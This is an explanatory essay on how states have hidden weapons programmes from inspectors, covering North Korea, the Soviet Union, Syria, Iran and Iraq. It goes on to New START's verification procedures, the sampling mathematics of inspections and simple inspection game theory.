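In 1992, while one IAEA team examined South Africa's records, another found that North Korea had lied in its nuclear declaration. Most governments known to have lied about banned weapons maintained the lie for much longer. There have been few false nuclear declarations, so the five cases here include chemical and biological programmes, which states hide in similar ways.

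### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea gave the IAEA its baseline declaration in May 1992. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon and, nearby, a large "radiochemical laboratory" where it could separate plutonium from used fuel. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from some damaged fuel rods, and had obtained about 90 grams, roughly one-ninetieth of a significant quantity.

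Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the laboratory with cloth and sent the dust for analysis. Plutonium dust carries a date. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. After $t$ years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

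$$\frac{N_{\text{Am}}}{N_{\text{Pu}}} = e^{\lambda t} - 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{14.3}$$

Plutonium-241 decays into americium, giving about 5 americium atoms per 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead, they pointed to at least three rounds of separation, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium that North Korea showed the inspectors, although both supposedly came from the same batch.

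The samples proved that the declaration was false but could not show by how much, because a smear of dust does not reveal the size of the batch it came from. American intelligence thought the North might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The waste would have helped to settle the question, and American satellite photographs showed two places near the laboratory that seemed to store it and that North Korea had tried to disguise. In February 1993, nine months after the declaration, the IAEA asked to see them. This was a *challenge inspection*, an inspection at short notice of a site that the state has not declared. (The IAEA calls its own version a special inspection.)

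North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision in June, but in the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. An agreement with the United States that October froze the plants and postponed the accounting. The agreement collapsed in 2002 before the accounting was done, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA had exposed the lie in less than a year, but it never learned the true figure.

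### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons. The convention has no inspectorate and originally required no declarations, so for years the Soviet Union offered only statements that it had no such weapons. From 1987, members exchanged annual forms about their laboratories, and the Soviet forms did not mention a weapons programme.

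In fact, the Soviet Union had greatly expanded its programme around the time the convention took effect in 1975. It put much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made vaccines and other medicines. Tens of thousands of people in the programme worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. According to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until 1992, one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime.

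The best early clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned for the ban on biological weapons. After the Soviet collapse, Meselson's team was able to work in the city and mapped where the victims had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which contaminated meat could not explain.

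Satellites were little help, because the tanks are indoors and the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites beforehand and evaded most questions during the visit, but a scientist at one institute let slip that the staff worked on smallpox.

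President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia then filed a form acknowledging offensive work up to March of that year, but it gave few details and the United States considered it incomplete. A further round of visits broke down in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive biological programme, which Russia denies. Even with evidence from a defector, an accident and Yeltsin's admission, outsiders could not establish that the programme had ended.

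### Syria's growing list

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus that August killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients, and 41 facilities at 23 sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, oversaw the removal of the declared chemicals by June 2014 and their destruction by January 2016. So far as outsiders can tell, nearly everything Syria declared was real.

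Syria's declaration was far from complete, and inspectors had doubts almost at once. In 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to question Syria about the gaps. The team found traces of nerve agents in samples from sites where Syria said it had never made or handled them. The team also could not account for about 2,000 bomb casings that Syria said it had converted to conventional use. Syria kept revising its story to fit the findings and had amended the declaration 17 times by 2021. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

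The most damaging evidence came from further attacks. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, three years after Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin ingredients. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. They found impurities in the sarin indicating that its main ingredient had come from Syria's original stockpile, so Syria had apparently kept some back or made more by the same process. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council, and the government faced few other consequences for the false declaration.

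After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to help find and destroy what was left, and the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025. The organisation then estimated that more than 100 places might have been involved in the programme, several times the number Assad had declared. Inspectors visited five of the declared and undeclared locations in March 2025 and found that looters or bombs had damaged some of them. Many of the 100 may turn out to be unimportant, since the estimate comes from tips and intelligence, not inspections. But its size suggests that eleven years of questions had uncovered only part of the programme, even with inspectors in the country.

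### Iran's four undeclared sites

In March 2024 Iran told the IAEA that it had "completely declared" all its nuclear material and activities. By then the agency had spent five years asking about four places that Iran had never declared. The table combines the IAEA's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, with details from the agency's longer May assessment, as summarised in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

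| Site | What the IAEA thinks Iran did there | State of the site when inspectors came |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Turned uranium metal into neutron sources for testing, 2003 | Levelled in 2003–04, so no useful samples |
| Varamin | Processed uranium ore and converted it, 1999–2003 | Most buildings demolished in 2004, uranium particles in 2020 |
| Marivan | Tested explosives for a bomb, four times with a full-scale hemispherical system, 2003 | Uranium particles in 2020, but no access to the control bunker, which Iran later demolished |
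| Turquzabad | Stored equipment and perhaps nuclear material, 2009–18 | Ground scraped from November 2018, uranium particles in 2019 |

A neutron source like the one in the first row starts the chain reaction in a bomb. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) reported that the IAEA concluded the first three sites belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s.

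The IAEA did not find these sites through its routine visits to declared plants. Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran in January 2018, and the agency now has a copy. That September, Israel's prime minister publicly identified the storage site at Turquzabad. Commercial satellite images showed Iranian workers scraping the ground there from early November, but samples taken by inspectors in February 2019 still contained several kinds of uranium particle. Some were of low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, which forms in reactors and is almost absent from natural ore. The work at Varamin does not explain these particles, so at least some of the material at Turquzabad must have come from somewhere else.

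Iran's explanations have changed. In June 2023 it said it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find where the particles came from and that there had been no nuclear activity at Varamin or Turquzabad. In its reply to the May 2025 assessment, Iran said its security services had found new clues that sabotage or a malicious act had contaminated the sites. Sabotage does not explain why Iran demolished one site and scraped another before inspectors arrived, although it could explain the uranium particles.

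Discrepancies in a country's uranium accounts can also point to undeclared work. Iran carried out uranium metal experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000, and in 2003–04 it declared how much uranium the leftover waste contained. When Iran dissolved the waste at another plant in 2022, IAEA inspectors could measure the uranium and found less than Iran had declared. Iran corrected its books in early 2024, but that October it rejected the IAEA's conclusion that uranium was missing at the laboratory. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA thinks Iran made about 10 kg of undeclared metal in these experiments and used some of it at Lavisan-Shian. The agency can't tell whether the rest is still missing or Iran used it up or mixed it with declared material. Ten kilograms of natural uranium contains only about 70 grams of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb, but the discrepancy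 links a declared laboratory to a secret weapons site.

Albright and colleagues think the IAEA was too gentle. They argue that the weapons effort continued on a smaller scale after 2003. They also complain that the assessment left out the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran built in secret and which became public in 2009, after Western intelligence found it. They are long-standing critics of Iran, and Stricker works for a hawkish think tank, but their account of the four sites largely follows the agency's.

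The IAEA started asking about these places about 16 years after the work at Varamin ended, and took another six years to reach a formal conclusion. On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-member Board of Governors found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. The agency's statute required the Board to report this to the Security Council. According to the joint Western statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Board put off doing so at five meetings to give Iran time to cooperate.

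The Board voted by 23 votes to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) called it the first such referral in 20 years. The referral will probably achieve little, because Russia and China voted against it and both have a veto in the council, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out.

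### A stock that nobody can now verify

Iran's figures for its enriched uranium, by contrast, were about right as far as anyone knows, and inspectors had checked most of the stock themselves. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates how much Iran had on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. The last column shows the most uranium-235 that each part of the stock could contain.

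| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 |
| Other chemical forms, various levels | 834.4 | |
| Total | 9,874.9 | |

The 60 per cent material causes the most concern because it needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, around 90 per cent. It contains 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of this material and estimated the rest from what Iran had told it and how the plants had run.

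That estimate is now about a year and a half old, and nothing has replaced it. Inspectors stopped work when the bombing began. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026. In June the IAEA stated that it could not give "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium. The agency also does not know how many enrichment centrifuges Iran has, because it has not had access to the workshops that make and test them since February 2021.

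The agency's report of 13 November 2026 showed no improvement. In its article on the report, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the Associated Press wrote that Iran "maintains" a stock of 440.9 kg, but that is still the June 2025 figure. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that their only inspection in the latest quarter was instead at the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

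Satellite images have given the agency only hints. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Iran might have been moving the uranium, clearing rubble or reinforcing the entrance.

Iran has also declared an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has said only that the plant was "subjected to" attack.

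Iran argues that it cannot resume normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb it again. It also says that inspectors' information must stay confidential, and has objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. Its fear is understandable, since its attackers bombed plants that were under safeguards. The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Secrecy does little to protect the bombed plants, whose locations are well known, though it would do much more to protect uranium that Iran has moved since.

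Even full access might not let inspectors account for all of Iran's uranium. If they returned and recovered 400 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the missing 40.9 kg could contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, enough for one bomb. Iran could say that an explosion had scattered it, and inspectors would have to search the rubble for traces. Iran's declaration was probably true in June 2025, but it is now of little use because nobody has been able to monitor the material since.

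### How Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They counted the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it in place. Elsewhere on the same site, and at plants around the country, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors had no right to enter other buildings. They confirmed that what Iraq had declared was correct, but the declaration was badly incomplete.

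American intelligence also missed most of the programme. Planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the air war began in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than twenty sites. One reason was that Iraq had put its greatest effort into electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used the method in the 1940s and then largely abandoned it as too expensive, so analysts were not looking for it.

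After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional in April 1991 on Iraq declaring and giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq replied that it had no nuclear weapons programme. An Iraqi defector then told American officials about the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium, and overhead photographs showed crews moving large round objects between sites. In late June inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying the equipment near Fallujah. Guards fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed the convoy. In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes, which it had kept secret for about ten years.

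In the summer of 1991, Iraq destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons and missiles without telling inspectors, and kept few records. It also denied for four more years that it had ever made biological weapons. Inspectors became suspicious partly because Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. It had imported nearly 40 tonnes in 1988, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. On 1 July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents but still denied putting them in weapons.

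In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials, afraid of what he would reveal, led inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents. They also admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a nuclear bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel.

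The discoveries of 1991 led IAEA members to agree on the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must declare more about their nuclear industry and give inspectors access to more places. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

### The declaration that was largely true

Kamel also told the inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons four years earlier. He was largely right, but his defection became famous as evidence of Iraqi lying.

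Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies said in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts dissented from the nuclear judgement. The estimate relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but they were for artillery rockets. The estimate also relied heavily on an Iraqi in Germany known as Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories.

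In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance and demanded a complete declaration within 30 days. On 7 December Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages, in which it said it had no banned weapons. Much of the text repeated old declarations, and it did little to answer the inspectors' outstanding questions. One question was about chemical bombs. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 of them between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document showed that it had used about 13,000. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the council that the missing 6,500 bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. He said Iraq had not accounted for the bombs, but he did not say that they still existed.

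Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found some empty chemical warheads and a missile that flew further than the permitted 150 km, which Iraq had itself reported. The IAEA told the council on 7 March 2003 that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks that year. Over the following years troops found several thousand old chemical shells, many of them corroded, so Iraq's declaration was not fully accurate. But Iraq had no active programme or usable arsenal of the kind the American estimate described. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies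 had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

### How an old lie ruins a new truth

A declaration is informative only if a state that had hidden weapons would have been less likely to make it. Let $p$ be an observer's belief, before the declaration, that a state has hidden weapons, and let $q$ be the chance that it would deny them if it did. An innocent state always denies having them. After a denial, the observer's belief should be

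$$P(\text{weapons} \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1 - p)}$$

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a state has weapons, and the state then denies it. If a guilty state would lie only one time in five, because it usually keeps its word or fears exposure, the denial lowers the observer's estimate to 23 per cent. If it would lie 95 times in 100, the estimate falls only to 59 per cent. By 2002, few governments doubted that Saddam Hussein would deny having weapons whether he had them or not, so they learned almost nothing from his denial.

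The same formula applies to inspections that find nothing, with $q$ as the chance that inspectors would miss weapons that were there. If that chance is one in five, an empty search also cuts the belief from 60 to 23 per cent. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so its critics assumed it could do so again and treated hundreds of empty searches as proof of how well it hid weapons. In 1960, the US Air Force had reasoned the same way about missing Soviet missile sites.

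Iraq had also destroyed much of the evidence that might have cleared it. In 1991 it secretly blew up weapons that inspectors could have counted, and by 2002 its officials were trying to prove their case with soil samples, fragments and the memories of those involved. South Africa had also dismantled its weapons in secret, but had kept its uranium records. Iraq had already given the United Nations several "full, final and complete" accounts of its biological programme that turned out to be false, so another long document had little credibility.

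The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to believe Iraq might still have chemical or biological weapons. He could not easily reassure the Security Council without also reassuring Iran.

Iraq's old lies were only one cause of the war. The Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, and might have dismissed even a much better declaration. The intelligence agencies also made their own mistakes with the tubes and Curveball. But Iraq's past deception helps explain why many officials who opposed the war also believed Iraq had something to hide. The agencies had underestimated Iraq before 1991, which made them more willing to believe the worst in 2002.

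### What exposed the gaps

| Case | What the state left out | What exposed it | Time to exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | At least two plutonium campaigns | Inspectors' samples, then satellite images | Under a year | Refused access, later built bombs |
| Soviet Union, from 1975 | An entire biological weapons programme | A defector | 14 years | Admission in 1992, military laboratories still closed |
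| Syria, 2013 | Nerve agent work, munitions and sites | Samples, new attacks, fall of the government | Months for the first gaps, over 11 years for open access | Repeated amendments, loss of voting rights |
| Iran, work up to 2003 | Four sites and some uranium metal | Stolen documents, satellite images, samples | About 16 years | Referral to the Security Council in 2026 |
| Iraq, 1980s to 1991 | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | Defeat in war, a defector, overhead images | About 10 years | Dismantlement, sanctions, wider IAEA powers |
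| Iraq, 2002 | Little of importance | Invasion found no active programme | Under 2 years to confirm it was mostly true | War before confirmation |

All five accounts were false mainly because they left things out. Much of what these states did declare was real, including Iraq's reactor fuel and Syria's 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

North Korea is the only case in the table in which routine inspection of a declared plant led to the first clear discovery, and inspectors there used a sampling method that North Korea seems not to have expected. In the other cases, the discovery came after someone inside the programme talked, spies stole its documents, or its government lost a war or fell. Samples were valuable in Iran, but inspectors first needed to know where to take them. Defectors can mislead, as Curveball did, so physical evidence is also a check on human sources.

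Inspections still matter more than the table suggests. They may have deterred some states from cheating, and those cases would not appear in the table. Inspectors also obtained the specific statements, such as North Korea's figure of 90 grams, that later evidence could contradict.

The table's largest weakness is that it includes only lies that were discovered. The five cases could be the only five attempts or five out of fifty, and we cannot tell which from the table. The table probably also exaggerates the role of defeat and collapse, since a stable government with loyal scientists is more likely to keep its secret. It probably understates the time to exposure too, because it omits lies that are still hidden. A lie that began in 2015 and will take 20 years to uncover could not appear in the table before 2035.

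## What a false starting figure does to a treaty's checks

Suppose a state has 1,050 warheads but declares only 1,000 when a treaty begins. Over the next ten years it takes 700 apart in front of inspectors, who confirm every one. Its declared total is then 300, and inspectors find all 300, but the state really has 350. The 50 undeclared warheads were about 5 per cent of its arsenal at the start and are now about 14 per cent. Later checks compare what a state has with its baseline declaration and the changes it has reported since, so the state can pass them all while the total stays wrong.

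### How New START used its data

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, each side gave the other a baseline declaration of the number, type and location of these weapons. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, in which the US government explained the treaty to the Senate, describes how the two sides updated and checked this declaration.

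Each side updated its figures every six months and reported individual changes in between. If a crew removed a missile from its silo for repairs, their government had to notify the other side within five days. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that American satellites could watch for it. Every missile and heavy bomber had a serial number, called a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the list. The two governments exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year, about five a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*.

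Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in that first year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons. The other eight were for places such as storage depots, or for confirming that the other side had destroyed or converted a weapon.

A team visiting a missile base landed at an agreed airport and usually named the base within four hours. An hour after that, the hosts had to stop moving missiles out of the base or working on their warheads. They had up to 24 hours after the team named the base to bring the inspectors there. On arrival, the inspectors received a written count of the warheads on each deployed missile at the base, and only then chose one missile to check. Its warheads were covered, and each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count them from no more than five metres away.

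This order of events made a few checks go a long way, because the hosts had to commit themselves on every missile before they knew which one the team would pick. Suppose Russia had 500 deployed missiles and had secretly put an extra warhead on 50 of them. Ten random checks a year would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50 in the first year, and 88 per cent within two years. If Russia had overloaded only ten missiles, the chance in the first year would have been 18 per cent. (The real odds were somewhat different, since teams chose a base before a missile and spent some of their visits on bombers.)

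The inspectors did not have to establish that a warhead was nuclear, because a conventional warhead on one of these missiles also counted towards the limit. Russia would therefore have gained nothing by declaring a dummy. Neither side had to let the other measure a real warhead, which would have been much harder to negotiate.

Inspectors could search a declared base for missiles that were missing from the list, but they had no right to visit a place that had never been on the list. Each side relied on its national technical means to find weapons elsewhere, and the treaty prohibited each from jamming the other's satellites or hiding missiles from them.

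The notices and serial numbers also made it harder to hide missiles. If a satellite photographed a new missile leaving the factory without notice, or an inspector read a serial number that was not on the list, the United States would have had evidence of a hidden missile. To avoid this, Russia would have had to build secret factories, bases and repair shops, and keep such missiles away from the declared ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argued that the whole system would reveal any "militarily significant" breach. The group campaigns for arms control, but its argument is convincing for missiles. It doesn't extend to warheads in storage, which the treaty neither limited nor counted.

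### How many items inspectors need to check

Inspectors who cannot check everything need to know how many items to sample. Suppose a declaration lists $N$ items, $d$ of them are false, and inspectors check $n$ at random. Each false item escapes with probability $1 - n/N$, so the chance $\beta$ that all of them escape is about

$$\beta \approx \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{d}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

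If a state declares 1,000 items and 20 are false, inspectors who accept a 10 per cent chance of missing all 20 need to check about 109 items. The table gives the number of checks for other cases, rounded up.

| False items among 1,000 | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 900 | 990 |
| 5 | 130 | 370 | 602 |
| 20 | 35 | 109 | 206 |
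| 100 | 7 | 23 | 46 |

The formula is a good approximation. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr, who both worked at the IAEA, show that an exact calculation never saves the agency more than three samples in any case relevant to safeguards.

Sampling catches widespread falsification with few checks but is a poor way to find one or two false items. It also requires inspectors to check a larger share of a short list. If 2 per cent of the items are false, they need 115 checks for a list of 10,000 and 69 for a list of 100.

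Inspectors don't know $d$, so they have to decide how large a violation they need to catch. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course for safeguards staff, gives the example of a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA sets a significant quantity at 75 kg of uranium-235 for this low-enriched fuel, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb. A state would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies to obtain that much. The IAEA aims for a 50 per cent chance of detection with such fuel, so inspectors need to check only five assemblies. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium the goal is 90 per cent, which would require 15 checks in the same example.

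Each assembled warhead is already a bomb, so inspectors may want to catch even a single false entry.

Checks can also fail. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which considers how to search satellites for nuclear warheads, accounts for this by dividing the required number of checks, $n$, by $\kappa$, the chance that an inspection detects a warhead that is present. If inspectors missed half of the false items they checked, they would need 218 checks instead of 109. If only one item were false, they could check the entire list and still have only a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

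### Items that are not on the list

All these calculations assume that the false item is on the list. If a state accurately declares 1,000 warheads but keeps 50 more in an undeclared tunnel, inspectors who check all 1,000 still have no chance of finding any of the 50. Checking more of the declared warheads would make inspectors surer that the declaration is correct, but not that it is complete.

Inspectors could instead make their own list of places where something might be hidden. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) applies the sampling formula to secret AI data centres by treating every site large enough to conceal one as a candidate. The same approach would be slow for warheads. If a country had 2,000 suitable buildings and five contained hidden weapons, inspectors would need 739 visits for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. At New START's rate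 of 18 inspections a year, that would take 41 years.

Intelligence can greatly shorten the search. A random visit in this example has a 1 in 400 chance of success. If a defector or a satellite photograph raises the chance for one building to 30 per cent, a single visit there has the same chance of success as 120 random visits. Challenge inspections therefore matter even if inspectors make very few. They also make hiding harder, since a state that knows inspectors may visit any building has to be ready to empty it quickly.

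States dislike challenge inspections because they may expose military secrets unrelated to the treaty, and a rival could request one to learn them. The inspected state may refuse, as North Korea did in 1993, and a refusal is suspicious but doesn't reveal what is inside. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand such inspections since 1997 and are not known to have used it, even against Syria. The right may still have deterred some cheating, but inspectors have no known experience of carrying out a real challenge inspection under the convention.

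### When a hidden stock matters

Fifty secret warheads would equal about 3 per cent of New START's limit of 1,550 and 50 per cent of a limit of 100. They would be the only arsenal in a world that had supposedly abolished nuclear weapons.

In an arsenal as large as Russia's, 50 hidden warheads would have changed little. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates from the Federation of American Scientists' figures that Russia could add 1,114 warheads from its reserve to its existing missiles and bombers. The treaty allowed Russia to own these warheads as long as it did not deploy them. Another 50 would have increased the reserve by less than 5 per cent, and they would have needed the same space on missiles as the others.

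If arsenals are small, 50 hidden warheads could be decisive. Suppose two states agree to keep 100 warheads each, each on a missile in its own silo. If one state fires a warhead at each of the other's silos, it has none left to threaten the survivors. With 50 hidden warheads and the missiles to carry them, it could fire 100 and keep 50. It might still not dare to attack, since some silos would probably survive. The hidden warheads would be much less useful if the other state kept its warheads on submarines at sea, because the attacker could not find them.

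The same error in a starting figure can matter more when a treaty's limit is lower. If estimates of Russia's stockpile were uncertain by 300 warheads, roughly the gap between Strategic Command's figure and the researchers' earlier estimate, that would be awkward under a limit of 1,550 and would make a limit of 300 almost meaningless. States that want very deep cuts need to settle their starting figures early, while records and witnesses survive and the errors are still small compared with the arsenals.

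The danger of a breach depends as much on its timing as on its size. Knox estimates that the United States could increase the weapons at its bomber bases from 300 to 780 within weeks, and add about 950 warheads to its submarines in roughly six months. Even if it discovered a 50-warhead Russian breach a year late, it could still respond before the breach made much difference. A large and rapid breach would be more dangerous. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told senators in February 2026 that Russia could quickly get ahead in loading extra warheads if both sides abandoned the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

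### Every violation, or only the dangerous ones?

American officials have argued for decades about how much a treaty's checks should be able to catch. Paul Nitze, one of President Reagan's arms control advisers, gave the usual answer in 1988, when the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He thought verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should be able to detect a pattern of smaller violations.

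Others wanted the United States to catch and punish any violation. They argued that a state which gets away with a small breach will try a larger one, and that a government which calls a breach insignificant is changing the treaty's terms in the cheater's favour. They added that inspectors who find one hidden missile don't know whether there are ten more. Their strongest example was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites discovered in 1983. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 permitted new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Some American experts thought it poorly suited to running a missile defence. The Soviet Union insisted for six years that the radar was for tracking satellites, then admitted in 1989 that it was a violation.

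Under the stricter standard, the sampling formula gives 900 checks for a 90 per cent chance of catching a single false item among 1,000, compared with about 45 checks for the same chance of detecting a breach of 50 items. A government that refuses to sign a treaty whose inspections could miss one warhead will probably have no treaty and no inspectors, and so will know less about its rival.

Nitze's standard seems the better guide to how much monitoring to build, at least while arsenals are large. The case for responding to small violations is also strong. The two are compatible, because a government can accept that it will miss some small violations and still challenge every one it finds.

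In his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection—What?*, Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of discovery does not deter a state unless it expects to lose something if caught. A violator can deny everything, blame the other side or claim that the treaty permits what it did. The injured government may not want to reveal its intelligence sources or pay for new weapons, and its allies may prefer not to believe the evidence. Britain and France knew in the 1930s that Germany was breaking the limits of the Treaty of Versailles, and did little about it.

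### A simple inspection game

Game theorists have studied Iklé's problem since the 1960s. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the work to Dresher and Kuhn, who modelled a state that wants to break an arms treaty secretly and an inspector who can't look everywhere.

In a simple version, a state gains $g$ if it cheats and escapes detection, loses $L$ if the inspector catches it, and gets nothing extra if it complies. If $s$ is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average when

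$$(1-s)\,g - sL > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad s < \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If a state would lose four times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating undetected, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the loss and gain are equal, the chance must be 50 per cent. If detection has no consequences, the loss is zero and only certain detection will deter the state, so better sensors can't fully make up for a weak response.

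The inspector also chooses whether to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs $c$, catches a cheater with probability $\kappa$ and prevents harm worth $H$ when it does. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the probability of cheating, $q$, is above $c/(\kappa H)$. With a cost of 1, a harm of 20 and a 50 per cent success rate, that threshold is 10 per cent. If the state cheated less often than this, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and the state would then be tempted to cheat. In equilibrium, the state cheats 10 per cent of the time and the inspector inspects just often enough to make the state indifferent between cheating and complying. Heavier penalties don't reduce cheating in this version of the game, because the inspector responds to them by inspecting less.

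Inspectors can avoid this by committing in advance to inspect often enough, whether or not they suspect anything. The state then does better by complying. An annual quota like New START's works roughly this way if both sides use it every year, as they did until 2020. Real governments don't calculate exact odds when deciding whether to cheat, and nobody can reliably estimate $g$ or $L$.

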